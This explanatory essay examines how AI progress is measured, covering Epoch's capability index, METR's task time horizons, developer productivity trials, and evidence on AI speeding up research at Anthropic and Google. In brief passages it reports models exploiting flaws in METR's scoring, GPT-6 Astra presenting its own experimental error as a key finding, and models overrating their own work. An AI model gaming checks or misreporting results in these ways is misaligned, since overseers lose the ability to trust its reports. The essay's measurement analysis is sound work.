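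Anthropic publishes a version of the index for its own models, which it introduced in April 2026 in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The index uses scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its values can't be compared directly with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3, depending on which of three models was used as the point where the lines meet.

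| Lines meet at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break date by less than three months changed the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one from just under two to more than four. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the earlier pace, so the choice of date determines whether the apparent acceleration crosses it. Under the policy, Anthropic also had to consider whether AI caused the speed-up. It concluded that AI had not, since it could trace the gains it identified to human research.

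There is little evidence for the higher figure. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line has only two models, announced 61 days apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later with the same abilities, the slope would have been about a third lower. Mythos's score was also imprecise because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

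Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. It came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored 1.0 point above a line through the earlier models, compared with 5.8 for Mythos. Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, so it doesn't affect the ratio. It is also weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, since nine days was too short for Mythos to have helped much in building it. But it suggests that whatever made Mythos better had not yet improved all of Anthropic's models. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which could mean it was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic may have made this progress sooner than it otherwise would have by spending more on training, and it can't keep increasing its spending at that rate.

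The size of the jump also depends on which models the trend line includes. An outside estimate that converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale put Mythos at about 161, when Epoch's trend for the whole industry was at 159.5. Todd was told that even 161 was probably slightly too high. Mythos was therefore far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but only a little ahead of the industry's trend, because Anthropic had been behind. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 scored 155 in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a month later. A company catching up with its rivals will have a steep trend line for a while even if the industry's best models are improving at a steady pace.

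### Lewis's objection to the scale

Anyone can redraw the line with a different break date and see how much changes, but the scale on the vertical axis is much harder to check. Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, criticizes that scale.

Lewis argues that the sizes of the steps come from the S-curve in the formula. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as 10 points, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Nobody has measured whether these are equal gains in ability. If Epoch replaced the S-curve with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, the first rise would count for about one and a half times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues, whose paper introduced the method, found that such a line explained the scores about as well as the S-curve did (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data can't show which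 sizes are right.

This alone is a limited problem. Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would change the details but not the broad picture. The more serious problem is that the formula uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark and only lets it shift and stretch. It is hard to see why scores on chess puzzles and science questions should both depend on general capability in exactly that way. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, making the index an ordinal scale.

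Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many models released in between made GPT-5 seem less striking, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Lewis sees the result as simply a consequence of using assumptions to set the size of the steps.

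Lewis suggests that the 2024 bend could come from a change in the benchmarks, without any acceleration in progress. Benchmarks published from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and most of them test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. They arrived at about the same time as reasoning models, which are especially good at those tasks.

Steeper tests don't create a bend if the index estimates their slopes correctly. In the example with three models, a steeper slope on the hard test made New's lead smaller. But the version of the index that Lewis examined pulled the slopes towards a common value to keep the estimates stable. When Lewis switched this off, the newer tests came out about twice as steep as the older ones. If a test's true slope is 0.2 and the index estimates it as 0.15, gains on that test will look a third larger than they should.

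A change in the mix of abilities tested could also make progress appear to speed up or slow down. Suppose models improve at a constant 6 points a year in reading and 14 points a year in reasoning. An index that relied on reading tests until 2024 and on reasoning tests after that would show a sharp acceleration. The mix affects real scores too. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, with a record 170 on mathematics, but trailed it on software by 164 to 167. More software tests in the index could have reversed the order. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* responds to this kind of problem by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one.

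Epoch's evidence fits Lewis's account fairly well. The WeirdML record uses the same test throughout and shows no bend in 2024. In the mathematics index, the only test from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others, and Lewis thinks the bend looks smaller than in the ECI. Lewis believes a similar change of tests affects the time horizon. If so, the three measures that sped up don't confirm one another.

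But Epoch's explanation for WeirdML is at least as plausible, and Lewis says the evidence is far from conclusive. The newer tests may really be steeper, and the index may be handling them correctly. Older tests may also look shallow only because recent models all score near the top of them.

The index's one-off jump is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024, compared with 129.1 for its GPT-4o a month earlier. Researchers could give both models the same tests, so changes in the tests over time can't explain the gap. A mix of tests that favours reasoning can exaggerate it, but o1 also did far better than GPT-4o on a single mathematics competition, so the improvement in reasoning was real and sudden.

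The faster yearly pace is harder to interpret. Models without reasoning also started improving faster in early 2024, when new benchmarks were arriving but there was no new kind of model to explain the change. Lewis's account predicts this pattern, but a real acceleration would also produce it.

Recalculating the index using only benchmarks that are older than the models they score would provide more evidence. When a reader suggested this, even Lewis guessed that the bend would shrink only slightly, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a bend on this scale means that AI in general sped up.

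Epoch does not appear to have published a direct reply. Barry commented on a draft of the essay, but his "pretty conclusive" remark predates it. The Bayesian method that Epoch adopted in November estimates from the data how strongly to pull the slopes together, which may help with the steeper tests. But it still uses an S-curve of the same shape for every benchmark, so Lewis's main objection stands. The ECI is good evidence that models began improving faster in 2024 at the kind of work these benchmarks contain. The figures of 14 and 6 points a year are much less reliable and do not establish that AI is now advancing 2.3 times as fast.

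### The missing decade

The ECI can't be used to compare the present pace of progress with that of the 2010s. Epoch's current series starts in 2023, and the April study went back only to March 2022, by adding a result for GPT-3.5. Neither covers the narrow systems that labelled photographs or read invoices.

Lewis infers that Epoch left out earlier models because the data on them are too sparse. The formula would work for older models, and the index already includes some older benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. To add GPT-2 or GPT-3, Epoch would need at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each, on tests that somewhat better models have also taken without scoring near 100%. GPT-2 would need very easy tests, and the index would then need a chain of models to connect those tests to harder ones. Researchers could still collect GPT-2's scores, because OpenAI published the model's parameters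 and anyone can run it today.

The formula is poorly suited to comparing narrow models with general ones because it assumes that one general ability underlies every score. AlexNet shares a test with today's general models, since GPT-5.4 has been tested on ImageNet. But GPT-5.4 scored about the same there as VGG-16, a 2014 network that can only classify photographs. If ImageNet were the only link, the formula would give GPT-5.4 and VGG-16 about the same capability.

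Linking narrow and general systems fairly in one index would require several tests that work for both, with the same inputs and scoring, and scores well away from 0 and 100%. Document extraction comes closest to meeting these conditions. Researchers could run LayoutLM and GPT-5 on the same receipts, forms, checks and invoices, and build an index of document extraction from the results. But LayoutLM would need separate training for each type of document, so the index would have to count it as four models with one score each, while GPT-5 could be used on all four types unchanged.

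## Task length as a measure of progress

Epoch's index has no natural unit, so a gain of ten points is hard to picture. METR instead measures progress by the time a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR's method predicts that the model has a 50% chance of success. Time is on a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice another, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

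### From human times to a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours has a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

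For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks that take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. They include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier. Each model attempts every task several times as an agent, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then check suspicious runs in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

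Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, applied to the logarithm of task length. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

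In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo 2025). Together these figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about 66% of tasks that take a person one hour and 26% of those that take eight hours.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time across two-hour tasks, not that it has an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts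 at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on how many different tasks are close to it in length. The original set had few such tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out in December 2025 that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models had advanced that year.

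### Seven years of doublings

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

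In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 others, mostly because instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the estimates from both the old and revised sets.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
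| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the original tasks, GPT-4's horizon rose by 57% between March and November 2023. On the revised ones it hardly moved. The revision lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones, so recent growth came out faster:

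| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The trend before 2023 is based on those three models.

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for newer models, which is good evidence that growth sped up. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, since the revision alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

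When the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, each doubling adds more hours than the last. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. That increase of about seven hours was larger than the total gain from all earlier progress in computing, up to and including Opus 4.5.

Lewis, who criticized the scale of Epoch's index, takes this as a sign that hours are the wrong scale for ability. Each time the horizon doubles, the share of METR's tasks solved rises by only about 6 percentage points. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the human completion times METR measured, which multiply as tasks get steadily harder. Hours may still matter to someone who pays for work by the hour. But for a claim that ability is improving faster, a shorter doubling time is much better evidence than larger gains in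 hours.

METR fits an exponential to the horizons because, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-curve that levels off, like the one Ge and colleagues fitted, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. That is a good reason to distrust any particular predicted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. METR's comparison is weaker evidence about acceleration because it stops in March 2025. Epoch later compared eight curves, allowing for a change of pace, and found that the pace had changed.

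### Running out of hard tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks behind the estimates took people eight hours or less, and the best models were nearing the limit of what those tasks could measure. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. On May 8, 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That range includes the 17 hours often quoted for the best models of that spring.

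Alexander Barry had shown in March, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that the tasks only weakly constrained horizon estimates for the best models. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, and with no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, a gentler curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

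The curve's gentle slope also lowers the 80% horizon, which was a little over an hour for Opus 4.6. Fitting other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. When Barry left out METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

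The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

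Errors of this size have little effect on the long trend. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 7 hours 11 minutes, the average is one every 5.0 months. But such errors have a large effect over short periods. With the same correction, Opus 4.6's horizon is about a third longer than Opus 4.5's, instead of more than double. Claims that the pace has just changed usually depend on one or two of the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain.

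### Longer tasks in November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results on a new set of tasks, many of them far longer than earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

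A doubling every 3.6 months is slightly faster than the four months METR had suggested for 2024, but slower than the 89 days (2.9 months) it calculated in January for models released since 2024. Neither comparison shows a change of pace, because METR changed the tasks between estimates, and January's revision had shown how much such changes can affect the estimate.

METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks, understandably, since a single timing would take a week. If the estimates were all too high by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the longest tasks would be more serious. If the estimates were right for one-day tasks but twice the true length for one-week tasks, the trend would show a doubling that never happened.

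METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and these tasks have no such check.

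Models have made some progress even on judgment tasks. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few of these tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them, so the 3.6-month figure is weak evidence about progress in choosing what to research.

### From 3 minutes to 30

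METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of task length in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise faster over some lengths than others. In their fuller version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it.

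Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty rises with length up to about 2 minutes, is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, and then rises again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. They tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the curves predicted better than a METR-style baseline on all 12 measures.

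The leading models crossed this flat stretch around the time that growth sped up. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour nine months later. The speed-up may therefore only reflect a part of the scale that was easier to cross.

But another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes that unlikely. They calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996). METR's estimates use a model's results on tasks of every length, so one flat stretch hardly distorts their overall pattern. The speed-up still appears when the chart shows ability instead of minutes. It would be a mistake to take METR's figures between 2 and 30 minutes literally as task lengths, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute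 the exponential growth.

They warn that nobody knows how difficulty relates to length beyond the tasks they studied, which took up to 30 hours. METR's November tasks are much longer than that. If difficulty barely increases with length over part of that range too, horizons will rise quickly with little gain in ability. If it increases unusually steeply, horizons will seem to stall while models keep improving.

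### Short tasks joined to long ones

Lewis offers another explanation for the speed-up in 2024. METR built its scale by joining a set of very short software tasks, roughly the easiest quarter, to sets of longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that all have to go right, so a small gain in reliability on each step makes a large difference. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%.

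Steady improvement could therefore look slow while models were solving the short tasks and fast once they reached the long ones. The share of METR's tasks that models solved did start to rise faster once it reached about 25%, close to where the short tasks end. Lewis thinks METR's scale shares this flaw with Epoch's index.

Barry's note contains some evidence against this. For models from GPT-4 onwards, dropping the short tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%, so the join can't explain much of the large change of pace among those models. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to about 5 in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. It then rose to 60 minutes by February 2025, or 3.6 doublings in nine months.

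Lewis's argument is stronger for the years before GPT-4. GPT-2's 2-second horizon falls among the short tasks, so the join may well distort any comparison of growth before and since 2023.

### Horizons outside software

The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and models do worse on messier tasks.

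METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models misread the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. Horizons that AI companies have measured on their own employees' work are also much shorter than METR's.

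A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings. If both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would be about two years behind software. That lag would change if one grew faster than the other.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to the WeirdML benchmark, using language models to estimate how long each task would take a person. It found a broadly similar rate, with time horizons doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. A single trend fitted the whole period well, much as a straight line had fitted WeirdML in Epoch's study.

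The method fails for some kinds of work, because how long a task takes people does not predict whether a model will fail it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and models' success, though higher-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR had a similar problem with tasks about understanding videos. Even where the method works, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) cautions that a horizon summarises results on one benchmark and depends on the people who set the human times.

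### The trend run back to 2012

METR's record starts with GPT-2, but it is easy to work out what the seven-month doubling would imply for September 2012, the month of AlexNet's contest. METR has not published this calculation, which is this reference's own. From September 2012 to February 2019 is 77 months, or 11 doublings:

2 seconds / 2¹¹ = 2 / 2,048 ≈ 0.001 seconds

The best AI of 2012 would therefore have had a time horizon of about a thousandth of a second. This figure can't be tested, because people can't complete any task that quickly and METR's shortest tasks take about a second.

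Yet template-based extraction systems of that era could already copy ten fields from a paper invoice into a computer, for any supplier whose layout someone had marked up. Typing those fields takes a clerk perhaps a minute or two, roughly 100,000 times the extrapolated horizon.

The contradiction arises because a template system's success depended very little on how long the work took a person. It could read a long invoice from a familiar supplier and fail on a short one from a new supplier. It would have failed all of METR's tasks, even the two-second ones, because it could not follow instructions. METR's method works only if success falls as tasks get longer, so it can't produce a meaningful horizon for a system like this. The same is true of a pocket calculator, which instantly does long divisions that would take a person all afternoon.

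The doubling trend tracks general language models' improvement on software tasks. Narrow systems did not follow an earlier part of that trend, progressing from tasks of a thousandth of a second to tasks of two seconds, so it can't show how fast AI improved between AlexNet and GPT-2.

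## Evidence from real work and from inside AI companies

Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks and most benchmarks, so scores could rise a lot without people getting much more done. The most direct check is to time people doing some of their usual work with AI and some without it.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. According to their abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

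Assigning tasks at random matters because developers would otherwise use AI on the tasks that suit it, and those tasks might have gone faster even without AI.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026), so the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but strong evidence that it didn't give them the speed-up they expected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already succeed half the time on METR test tasks that take a person about an hour. But that estimate is for someone new to the task, and the developers in the trial knew their own code very well, which probably left AI with less to add.

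The developers' own impressions were off by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them, including AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
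|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them again, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers appear to have gone from slower with AI to faster in under a year. But both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to AI's effect and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

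The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

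Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is 10%.

The original trial had some of this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The bias was probably much stronger in the later experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of about 20% after trying to account for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen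 to give a high estimate. But nobody has timed the missing tasks, so the true speed-up could be higher.

Measuring how long a task takes has become harder, because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes. Some developers also said that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or that the quality of the finished code differed.

This makes the design a poor way to track the pace of progress. As AI gets more useful, more people refuse to work without it, and the trial loses more of the tasks where AI helps most. A series of such trials could show a plateau in usefulness that never happened. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and choosing the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but more of them might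 refuse to take part.

### Epoch's staff and their tasks

Epoch AI tests whether models can do its employees' work without help, rather than timing people. It first tried this with one researcher's job, arguing that benchmarks keep having the same limitations. The researcher chose real tasks and judged the results, and the models failed every task.

In October 2026 Epoch published a larger version. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. People graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

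Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%. The items they met may have been the easy ones, so this score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

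An employee who finds that mistake has to discard the conclusion and rerun the experiment. Most of the value may depend on getting the last few items right, as with an invoice that has one wrong field. Hong and colleagues note that every output would have needed revision or been rejected.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round of tests on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's own capability index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which supports grading by hand.

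Fable's average rose by 17 points between the two rounds, while the leading GPT model's average stayed the same. If the tasks and grading were comparable, a higher index score went with better work for one company's models and no visible improvement for the other's. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are too few to show which result is typical.

The average is also a doubtful measure of pace. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for studying what AI still can't do, but it also removes successes from the average, which can then stay flat while models do more of the work. The number of tasks Epoch has handed over to AI, so far one, would be a better measure.

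### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies have information that no outside test can provide, such as the scores of unreleased models and how much their researchers rely on AI. Anthropic gave METR access to some of this information. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for its analysis.

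METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured.

The main number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared the yearly rise in scores since October 2025 with the yearly rise before then.

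| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also believable |

A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, and 2.9 would mean almost a tripling, so the choice of analysis matters more than the statistical error that the interval covers. The result is still better evidence than Anthropic's own calculation in April, because METR had about a year of data after the break, whereas one choice of break date in Anthropic's calculation left only two models on the later line.

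It also had unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the internal models makes that much harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't repeat this check because they can't test the internal models.

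Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's report gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Part of the gap may also come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to claims about the pace of AI in general.

Whether the ratio is above or below two matters to Anthropic because of the threshold in its safety policy. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was worded with less certainty, and that METR used its figures to calculate 1.97 on one indicator. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that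 the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The index has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the ratio is above or below two.

### How much of it came from AI

More computing, more staff or a good new idea could each cause an acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current one. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

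On the main estimate, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI's contribution, at the same share, would be about 0.3.

Measuring that share properly would require comparing Anthropic with an identical company that works without AI, which is impossible, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was constant until 2025, when it began to rise as Claude started running code itself. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and ignores their quality.

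Even a real eightfold speed-up in coding would speed up research by much less. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments take the rest. If AI makes only the coding eight times faster, the work takes

0.5 + 0.5 / 8 = 0.56

of the time it used to, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding takes a fifth of the time, research goes only 1.2 times as fast. And faster research need not mean faster gains in capability, since each further gain may take more work than the last.

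In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found it weak evidence, partly because of its few respondents and the framing of its questions. METR also cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

The strongest evidence for the 80% may be missing from the public version of METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed.

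Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion. Readers still have to take the conclusion, especially the 80% figure, partly on trust.

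### A different account from Google

Google DeepMind looked at the same question and reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes an internal capability index that rose steadily, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

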